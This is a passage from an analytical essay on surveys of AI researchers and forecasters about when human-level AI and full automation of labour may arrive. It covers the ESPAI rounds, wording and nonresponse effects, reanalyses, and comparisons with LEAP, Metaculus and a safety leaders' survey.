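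Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expect a catastrophe might give a later date for FAOL. This probably explains little of the gap. The HLMI curve is at 50% in 2047, when the FAOL curve is still below 20%. If the two milestones are the same, and a disruption would prevent both, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption before 2047 above 60% to account for the difference, and nothing suggests that they do.

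The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Of the occupations they named, 91 were in computing and mathematics, 77 in the sciences and 56 in healthcare. So respondents reached the FAOL question just after thinking about a job they considered among the hardest to automate, quite often one like their own. The HLMI question mentions "every task" but doesn't ask respondents to think of a difficult one.

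If this is the reason, it isn't obvious which date to trust more. Thinking of concrete cases may have reminded people of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked, or it may have focused them on one job that is unusually hard to automate. The organisers could test the explanation by having a random half of the HLMI group answer the occupation questions first.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. When testing the questions, Grace and colleagues found that people might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. People might also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, even though the question tells them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in their RAND report, so busy respondents could easily have made it too.

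### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio (2026) reported median years of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. This 56-year gap is smaller than in 2023 but still much longer than the 18 years between the survey and the median year for HLMI. The organisers still couldn't say what caused the gap.

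The method was much the same. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 people, or about 10%, replied. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, also gives a response rate of about a tenth. The organisers then removed almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people invited by mistake. This left 1,580 people for the analysis, or 8% of the addresses. The 10% response rate is still fair if mistaken invitations were about as common among the people who didn't reply.

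AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before. The smaller sample matters little, because the random error in an average of more than a thousand answers is tiny compared with the effects of wording.

The age of the answers is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the 2042 date as current opinion. Researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication, so a newspaper that reported in September 2026 that they "expect" HLMI by 2042 was reporting their earlier forecasts.

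### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The 2023 survey's median year is 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and most readers see only the HLMI year. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This is a small sample from what he calls a brief investigation, but someone who learned about the survey from these articles would very probably have seen 2047 and not 2116.

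He doesn't think printing the two dates side by side solves the problem, because people will still remember only one and can pick the one that suits them. He prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combine all the answers. More people received the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. He also replaced the mean of everyone's probabilities with the median. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

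These two changes have different effects, which are easy to confuse. The table compares his result with the earlier method's. (He puts the FAOL median at 2110 rather than the published 2116, a difference too small to matter here.) The third row shows what combining HLMI and FAOL but keeping the mean would give. Its exact years aren't available, but the first two rows set limits on them. With equal weights, the combined mean for any year is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. In 2110, for example, the curves are at 80% and 50%, so the combined mean is 65%.

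| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, mean | 2031–2047 | 2051–2110 | 2110–2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Combining the two questions moves the median year, while switching from the mean to the median has little effect on it. Even with the mean, combining them would shift the 50% year from 2047 to some time after 2051. When Adamczewski applied his own method to HLMI and FAOL separately, he got median years very similar to the published 2047 and 2116.

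Switching from the mean to the median mostly makes the curve narrower. With the mean, the combined forecast would reach 20% by 2047 at the latest and would not reach 80% until after 2110, perhaps centuries after. With the median, it goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years. Adamczewski found this pattern in every case he plotted, including individual occupations such as surgeon. In the early years, a minority who expect AI soon pull the mean above the median. In the later years, a minority who think it will take centuries, or will never happen, pull the mean below the median. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either minority is, so it starts lower and finishes higher.

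Both analyses use the same answers, so the narrower range doesn't mean that researchers are more certain than the original analysis suggested. Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and that he chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. A planner who wanted to know how late AI might arrive would be unwise to rely on his figure of 2103 without also looking at the mean.

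He is moderately confident in combining HLMI with FAOL, where the arguments are more evenly balanced. In favour, the two definitions seem to describe the same achievement, and chance alone decided who received which question. The organisers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ because of wording, so anyone who objects in principle to combining wordings should want four separate dates rather than two. Against combining them, an average is useful only if neither set of answers is simply mistaken. If many people took FAOL to mean that employers had adopted the machines, then 2073 mixes a forecast about feasibility with one about the economy, and it is hard to say what event it dates. The equal weighting is also a choice, and someone who thought the FAOL answers twice as trustworthy could justify a year well after 2073.

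### How much respondents disagree

Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, showing how far apart the respondents are. On his combined curve, the median chance of automation by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. He shaded only the middle half on his chart because he found wider bands less informative. A band holding the middle 95% of answers would have covered almost the whole plot.

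Some of this spread arises because respondents were asked different questions. A person who gave a low probability for 2048 may have received the FAOL question in the fixed-years form, and might have given a much higher one for HLMI. Adamczewski accepts that a purist could say expert opinion is unstable, rather than that experts disagree. But people disagree widely even when they answer identical questions. In the fixed-years form alone, the middle 70% of answers for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%.

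Adamczewski plotted respondents' probabilities of FAOL for 2080 and for 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with fewer people between them. A single date near the middle therefore describes neither group's view. The HLMI answers are more evenly spread.

Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far their own view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Forecasts of HLMI's timing were so scattered that many of those who said "not much" must have been far from most of their colleagues. They may have been comparing themselves with the people they work with, or with a headline year.

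Adamczewski recommends that anyone summarizing the survey in one sentence give two points on the curve. He suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. This is better than giving only "2073" because it doesn't imply that researchers have a particular year in mind. It still leaves out the disagreement among researchers, which needs another sentence.

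### The people who didn't reply

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. The response rate fell to about one in seven in 2023 and one in ten in 2024. If the people who reply expect AI sooner than those who don't, the median year will be earlier than it would be if everyone invited had replied.

Grace and colleagues answer that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A survey of life scientists got 15.7%. These comparisons show that ESPAI's organisers were competent at getting replies, but not that the people who replied were typical.

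A simple formula shows what would have to be true for the bias to matter:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average answer of those who replied − average answer of those who didn't).

Suppose that people who replied gave HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance on average, while those who didn't would have said 40%. At a 15% response rate, the survey's answer is too high by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. At 10%, it is too high by 9 points. The size of the error therefore depends almost entirely on how much the two groups differ, and very little on the fall in the response rate between 2023 and 2024. In the fixed-years answers, the average probability of HLMI rose from 35% at 20 years to 55% at 40, or about one percentage point a year. At that pace, an error of 8.5 points would make the median year eight or nine years too early. That would be serious, but it is about half the 17-year gap between the two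 forms of question and far smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

One commenter on Grace's (2024) summary of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. This is an objection to the survey's figures on risk. Whether it also applies to the dates depends on why those researchers are unconcerned. The survey missed some of the latest dates if they think powerful AI is a century away, or some of the earliest if they expect it soon but think it will be safe.

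Grace's replies apply to both kinds of question because they concern who took part. She and her colleagues tried to contact every author at the six venues. They kept the invitations vague, so people bored by talk of AI risk had little reason to ignore them, and offered $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. They also looked for response bias, both in who took the survey and in who answered particular questions, and found none large enough to affect the results much. These are good precautions, better than those of many surveys, but such checks cannot rule out a difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't, because nobody knows what the second group would have said.

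Differences in background are easier to check, and one is known to matter. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Suppose half of all the authors had studied in Asia but replied at half the rate of the rest. They would make up a third of the sample instead of half, and the date would be roughly two years too late. Even participation this uneven would shift the date less than a change of wording would.

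In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was so brief. Part of the criticism has no bearing on dates at all. In 2022, for example, only 149 people answered one version of the question about human extinction and 162 answered another. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the 2022 figures for extinction, but far more people gave dates for HLMI. (By 2023 the extinction questions had between 655 and 1,321 respondents each.)

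### Missing insiders and unskilled forecasters

Another objection is that the survey misses the people who know most. Its organisers find respondents through published papers, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems now publish less at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round themselves think researchers at these companies are probably under-represented.

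Inviting more company researchers would not change the median year much. Suppose they should make up 5% of the sample but none took part, and that they would have given HLMI by 2042 a 90% chance, compared with 50% for everyone else. Including them would raise the average from 50% to 52%. A bigger problem is that the survey counts every respondent equally. If a few hundred people have seen unreleased systems and thousands have not, the average will mostly reflect the opinions of those who have not, even if the sample is perfectly representative. Company researchers' forecasts may not deserve extra weight, though, because these researchers also have more reason than most to believe that their work is about to succeed.

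Finally, AI researchers are not necessarily skilled at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly. They defend the survey on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate. They recommend treating the survey as one source of evidence, alongside trends in computing hardware and the opinions of people with good forecasting records.

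They also regard the wording effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. Their most extreme example comes from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, and a date can't vary as much as a tiny probability can. But the HLMI answers did double when researchers had to give probabilities instead of years, and averaging doesn't remove this effect, because the fixed-years form pushed everyone who received it towards a later date. Surveying ten times as many researchers would let the organisers measure the gap between the two forms more precisely, but it wouldn't help them decide which form to believe.

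## Why do different groups of forecasters give different dates?

A change of wording can move the date by decades even within one survey. Surveys also differ in who responds, which event is forecast and when the questions are asked, so their dates are unlikely to agree. The table compares recent ones. The ESPAI dates are taken from Portfolio, and the LEAP dates come from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The volunteers' dates come from Metaculus, where the forecast for general AI is now earlier than it was in February 2026, when it stood at 2033. The last row comes from a survey of people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leading figures in AI safety and in work on other threats to humanity's survival.

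| Who answered | What would count | Condition | When they answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | FAOL: the same for every occupation | None | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
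| LEAP superforecasters | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | "General AI": one system can pass four tests, including a robotic one | None | Continuously (figure from after May 2026) | November 2030 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI": one system can pass a set of easier tests | None | Continuously (figure from after May 2026) | September 2027 |
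| 59 AI safety leaders | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | None | February 2026 | 2033 |

Only LEAP's two groups answered the same question. Any other two rows differ in what counts as reaching the milestone, who answered, or what condition the forecast assumes, and often in all three. A gap between two dates shows a disagreement about the future of AI only if these differences can't explain it.

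### Asking when a panel will agree

LEAP's experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute asked them and a group of superforecasters how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does.

The institute's definition of AGI is demanding because it requires a commercially available system to outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still not qualify if it were mediocre at diplomacy. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise as people use AI to get better at their jobs.

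Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting their own panel's future opinion. The institute can easily settle the question by asking the panel, without testing a machine in hundreds of occupations. But the panel might take years to recognise a system that meets the definition, or might agree too early because members have something looser in mind. The second mistake would be easy to make, since even the institute's own summary has a footnote that describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires more skill than the main definition does, but it doesn't require success in every occupation.

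The condition that agreement comes before 2100 matters more here than the wording. Under that condition, the experts' forecasts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, so the unconditional chances for those years are 20%, 40% and 60%. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. (If it rises faster at first and then slows down, it reaches 50% a year or so earlier.) Comparing this date, rather than 2050, with the researchers' 2042 widens the gap between the two groups from 8 years to about 15. The superforecasters' median probability of agreement before 2100 was also 80%, so their 2047 is also the year of only a 40% chance.

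The conversion is only illustrative because it treats the group's medians as if one person had given them all. Here are two invented panels of three people.

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Year of a 50% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, A | 95% | 2035 | Soon after 2035 |
| First panel, B | 80% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| First panel, C | 40% | 2090 | None before 2100 |
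| Second panel, D | 95% | 2050 | Soon after 2050 |
| Second panel, E | 80% | 2090 | In the 2090s |
| Second panel, F | 40% | 2035 | None before 2100 |

Both panels have a median probability of 80% and a median conditional year of 2050, so the conversion gives the same result for each. But the median of the panelists' individual overall dates is about 2057 in the first panel and in the 2090s in the second. The real experts are probably more like the first panel, because people who expect AGI soon are usually confident that it will come this century. The institute could check this by converting each panelist's answers separately.

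### Metaculus's volunteers and their four tests

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Users can discuss their reasoning in the comments. Metaculus combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", which it describes as based on a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The extra weight on recent forecasts can be very large. Under one published version of the formula, the site keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI, so the newest 60 or so forecasts would carry half of the total weight, and the oldest 950 together would carry about two millionths. This sensibly keeps forgotten forecasts from distorting the result, but it also means that the date can depend mostly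 on a few dozen people who visited the site recently, perhaps because of an impressive new model.

For the general AI question, Metaculus's criteria also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market. A single system must be able to do four things:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation, which may include images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it
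- assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large question-and-answer test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer to each.

The system must also be unified rather than a collection of specialised programs, so that it could, for instance, report on its progress while building the car.

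The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could do all of this, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A company's announcement could therefore settle the question before anyone has watched a robot build the car. The official date is the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the judgement comes later.

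Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users about a less demanding standard than general AI. A weakly general AI must pass tests that a typical college graduate could easily pass, including a less probing conversation test and a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Metaculus users give a 25% chance that such a system will exist by September 2026 and a 75% chance by November 2029. For general AI, the corresponding dates are March 2028 and October 2036.

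Metaculus users choose to take part and choose which questions to answer, so they are not a sample of experts or of any other definable group. The site's main subjects include AI and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), so it probably attracts people who already take advanced AI seriously. Some users are experts, but they don't have to give credentials. Users also aren't always serious. In October 2025, the page for weakly general AI listed factors that might change the date, along with users' votes. A Chinese war over Taiwan had 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22. Export controls on chips and delays to power grids, which plenty of experts would mention, had none.

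Metaculus has one advantage over an opinion poll because it scores its users. Over many questions, they and others learn how accurate they are. This helps less with AGI because neither question has resolved, so nobody has a score on them. The community prediction also weights forecasts by how recent they are, not by the forecaster's record.

### The safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security survey asked attendees for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. Like ESPAI, it asked about feasibility, not adoption.

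The 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance, and the middle half of their dates ran from 2031 to 2036. Of these people, 48 also gave a date for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030. The latest date anyone gave for an even chance was 2045, only three years after the researchers' median for HLMI. By contrast, at least a quarter of the answers in the 2023 researcher survey put the chance of full automation by 2048 at about 1% or less.

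Selection helps explain that contrast. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to make a career of preventing the disasters it might cause, so they are unlikely to become leaders in the field. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and some attendees had read one another's memos before answering. The 2033 date is therefore good evidence of this community's views, but not of the views of AI experts in general. It could still be the most accurate date in the table, since people who specialise in AGI may know things that others don't.

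### Which gaps are real disagreements?

Different definitions can explain why one group's date for a harder milestone is later than another group's date for an easier one. If the harder milestone has the earlier date, something other than definitions must explain the gap, because a harder milestone can't arrive before an easier one that it includes.

The researchers' date for HLMI is 2042, about 15 years earlier than LEAP's date of 2057. The definitions don't explain this gap, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would also meet nearly all of LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical work and allows five times the cost. The age of the answers doesn't explain it either, because most groups' forecasts got earlier between 2024 and 2026. LEAP's experts may expect slower progress, perhaps because they include economists and policy researchers.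 They may have allowed time for the panel to agree. Or the words "every occupation" may have made them think of difficult jobs, as the FAOL question seems to do. The published medians are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The 24-year gap between the safety leaders' date (2033) and the LEAP experts' date (2057) is similarly puzzling. The leaders' definition covers manual jobs, and several respondents said this had pushed their dates back, one of them by one to three years. Without manual work, the gap would presumably be slightly wider. But AI can meet the leaders' definition while failing at almost a tenth of all jobs, whereas LEAP's requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who thinks the last few occupations will take decades could accept both dates. The simplest way to find out how much the two groups disagree would be to ask each the other's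 question.

Differences in when the forecasts were made do not explain why Metaculus gives an earlier date than the researchers. In December 2024, while researchers were answering ESPAI, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2031, 11 years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI. The gap comes from a mixture of different people and different definitions.

Some gaps come only from how people summarise a forecast. Manifold's traders, using Metaculus's criteria, arrived at 2036, while Metaculus gives 2030, but Manifold's figure is a mean and Metaculus's is a median. Metaculus's forecast has a long tail of late dates, so its mean would also be well after 2030, and the two groups may hardly disagree.

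LEAP provides the cleanest comparisons because its groups answer identical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, using a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. Because all three groups were forecasting the same event, the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public is much more likely to reflect a real difference in expectations. Even on the condition that AGI comes this century, the same experts put it at 2050, 20 years after their date for the eight-hour tasks. The experts' dates for the two milestones were therefore much further apart than the three groups' dates for the eight-hour tasks.

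Events can also settle this disagreement fairly soon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate, and all three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed three hours and six minutes.

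## Has the consensus moved because the same people changed their minds?

In the eight years to December 2024, AI researchers' median year for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042. AI Impacts questions a fresh sample in each round of ESPAI, so its figures can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. Some may have, but some of the movement could also have come from a change in who answered, or in how the organisers asked the questions and combined the answers.

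### Dates and distances

A median can be given as a calendar year or as a distance from the survey. The table gives both for each round.

| Round | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 (at first 2059) | 38 (37) | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The distance to a forecast date shrinks by a year every year, even if nobody revises their forecast. The HLMI distance fell by 27 years, of which eight came from the passage of time and 19 from a change in the forecast.

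Portfolio still gives the 2022 forecast as 2059, which the organisers first published and later corrected to 2060. Grace and colleagues give 2060, but in one passage they describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which matches the older figure. The forecast therefore moved 12 or 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, depending on the source, but the one-year discrepancy is not important.

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and several other forecasts got later. The FAOL date moved 26 years later, and the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance went from 2025 to 2029. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, 15 had later dates in the later rounds. Then, in the fourteen or so months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The question of whether researchers changed their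 minds is therefore mainly about those months, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### How a median can fall when nobody changes their mind

Suppose an organiser asks five researchers when they expect HLMI. By the next survey, two have retired and two new researchers have replaced them.

| Researcher | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2035 |
| B | 2040 | 2040 |
| C | 2060 | 2060 |
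| D | 2080 | Retired |
| E | 2100 | Retired |
| F | Not yet in the field | 2032 |
| G | Not yet in the field | 2038 |
| **Median** | **2060** | **2038** |

The median has fallen by 22 years, although nobody has changed their mind. Even if A, B and C had each moved their dates two years *later*, the second median would still be 2038.

The mean is easier than the median to split into parts. If the people who answer both times make up the same share, s, of each survey, then

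change in mean = s × (change in the stayers' mean) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' mean − leavers' mean).

In the version where A, B and C move their forecasts two years later, the stayers' share, s, is 0.6, so they add 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 years to the mean. The newcomers' mean is 2035 and the leavers' mean is 2090, so turnover subtracts 0.4 × 55 = 22 years. The mean falls by 20.8 years, entirely because of turnover.

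A consensus can also move because the question changes or because the method of combining the answers changes. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about HLMI and FAOL, took medians instead of means, and got a median of 2073 for full automation. The original analysis of the same answers had given 2047 for HLMI. If the organisers had switched to his method that year without recalculating the earlier round, they would have reported that the forecast date for advanced AI had moved 13 years later (from 2060 to 2073) instead of 13 years earlier (to 2047).

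A consensus can change because individuals changed their minds, different people responded, the questions changed, the method of calculating the consensus changed, or some combination of these. The effect of a new method is the easiest to measure, because the organiser can apply the new calculation to the old answers. To measure the effect of new wording, the organiser can give the old wording to a random half of the new sample. Properly separating changes of mind from changes in who responded requires surveying the same people again.

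A question can change slightly between surveys even when its wording stays the same. Adamczewski points out that the fixed-years form asks about a set number of years from the survey date. In 2022, respondents gave probabilities of HLMI by 2032, 2042 and 2062, and in 2023 by 2033, 2043 and 2063. A respondent with unchanged beliefs should therefore have given slightly higher probabilities the second time. Fitting a curve to each person's answers accounts for this shift, which is missed when the raw percentages are compared.

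Surveys that draw a fresh random sample each time can measure how opinion in the field has moved, because chance differences between two large samples mostly cancel out. But people also join and leave the field, and these surveys can't directly separate the effect of that turnover from people changing their minds.

### From 2022 to 2023

Changes in method explain almost none of the 13-year fall. Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves the same way in both rounds. They replaced "never" with a different number of years in each round, but "never" answers add almost nothing to the average whichever number is used.

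The HLMI question also stayed the same. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey and added some questions, which could have affected the answers, since question order may be partly why forecasts for FAOL are so late. It would be surprising if modest rearrangement moved the HLMI forecast by more than a decade, but nobody has measured this.

The sample changed more obviously. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they invited everyone who had published at those two or at four more venues. Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the rest, and the two groups' median years for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year. Leaving out the four new venues would have changed the 2023 date by about a tenth of a year, so the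 fall from 2022 would have been practically the same.

The groups were also less than a year apart on most other milestones. The main exceptions were FAOL (6.3 years) and outperforming professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years). Even the FAOL date, which fell by 48 years, would shift by less than three years if the new venues were left out.

Turnover within the original venues could still explain the shift, since someone who published at NeurIPS in 2022 may not have been working on AI in 2021. If a third of the authors were new and nobody else had changed their mind, the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI about 39 years sooner than the people they replaced. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between a respondent's time in the field and their HLMI forecast. Their four experience groups had between 36 and 65 people each, which is too few to rule out a modest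 difference, but a gap of 39 years would probably have been visible.

A change in where respondents studied can't explain the fall either. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region was known. Even if the 2022 sample had, implausibly, included no such people, adding them in 2023 would have brought the forecast forward by only about four years.

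The pattern across milestones is better evidence that people changed their minds. If the organisers had simply reached more optimistic researchers in 2023, the dates for most milestones would probably have become earlier. Grace and colleagues compared answers from people in each survey who gave years for fixed probabilities, using means that left out the most extreme answers. The expected wait for an even chance of HLMI had shortened by about 12 years (with a confidence interval from 8 to 17), roughly one of which is the time between the surveys. The wait for AI to write bestselling fiction had shortened by six years, and the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer by five. ChatGPT was obviously relevant to both abilities. The waits for automating truck drivers, assembling LEGO and proving publishable theorems had hardly changed, and the wait for AI to do laundry had changed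 by less than a year.

Among the specific tasks and occupations in the survey, the forecast for the respondents' own job, AI researcher, changed the most. The expected wait for AI that could replace an AI researcher shortened by about 22 years on this measure, and AI Impacts reports that the date in the combined forecast moved 25 years earlier.

This explanation doesn't fit every milestone. The forecast dates for surgery and for a robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres moved closer by six years and more than three years respectively, though a chatbot is little evidence of progress on either. Perhaps some respondents became more optimistic about AI in general.

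Answers to questions on other subjects stayed more stable. In both years the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In both years the median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5%. A quite different set of people would probably have differed on these questions as well. (The *mean* chance of an extremely bad outcome did fall, from 14% to 9%, so the samples weren't alike in every respect.)

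These comparisons make it very likely that most of the 13-year fall came from researchers changing their minds. This is an inference, because nobody matched individual researchers' answers from 2022 and 2023.

The further five-year fall in 2024 is small enough that a change in who responded could more easily explain it. The organisers used the same six venues, but only a tenth of the people they invited replied. Still, the sample would have had to change quite a lot to account for the whole fall. For example, the share of respondents educated in Asia would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points.

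### People who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Most of the sample was new, and changes in wording make much of the data hard to compare with ESPAI's. According to Grace and colleagues, the survey went to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined median year for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. This fits the other evidence from that period, when the ESPAI date hardly moved and many other dates moved later. The follow-up took place three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether these people changed their minds afterwards.

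The best evidence on individual changes of mind since then comes from LEAP. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and it repeated the question in April and May 2026. Panelists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans.

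Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities, so someone who put 50% on Level 7 and 50% on Level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. The table shows the average expected level for people who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
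| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison includes 264 experts and superforecasters who all answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the rise. It excludes anyone who left the panel in between, and those people may have changed their minds differently.

Some participants' forecasts changed more than the panel's average did. While 74% of participants ended within one level of where they started, 15% (about 40 of the 264) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. A change of more than one level is large. The person in the example could make one by moving everything from Levels 7 and 8 to Levels 8 and 9, and then a little more. If all 264 had moved up by the average amount, nobody would have changed by more than a level.

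Twenty-nine people sharply lowered their estimates over nine months in which AI was improving quickly. Some may have had good reasons, such as disappointment with how slowly businesses were adopting AI. But some of the changes, in both directions, are probably noise. Few people have a precise opinion on whether AI's importance will be closer to that of electricity or agriculture, and they may not have remembered what they said the year before. This noise mostly cancels out in a group average, so the average change is more trustworthy than any one person's.

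Panelists' top choices also shifted upward. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", with 38%, to "technology of the century", with 43%, by 2026. The gap between the two groups' average expected levels fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters, who began lower, moved further. The gap between the experts and the public widened slightly.

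This question was about AI's impact by 2040, not when AGI will arrive, and either forecast can change without the other. For example, a panelist who still expects AGI in 2045 might raise her forecast of AI's impact by 2040 because existing AI already seems more useful. LEAP therefore shows that many of the same people came to expect more from AI, but not that they moved their AGI dates earlier. The institute could find out whether they did by asking the same panel its AGI question again.

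Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an exceptionally good record, did bring its AGI date forward. 80,000 Hours notes that the team's 2023 estimates put AGI considerably earlier than its 2022 estimates did, and gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The members may not have been exactly the same both times, and they are unusually interested in AI. Even so, comparing a small team's forecasts over time is much closer to asking the same people twice than comparing surveys of two separate samples is.

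### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus's median forecast for general AI has shortened more than the researchers'. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Grace and colleagues report that it was 2039 (16 years away) in 2023 and 2031 (six years away) in 2025.

Metaculus's forecast then moved later for a year, interrupting its decline since 2020. By February 2026 the median had risen two years to 2033, and the year for a 25% chance had risen from 2027 to 2029. The median was now seven years away, up from six a year earlier. Later in 2026 it moved earlier again, to November 2030.

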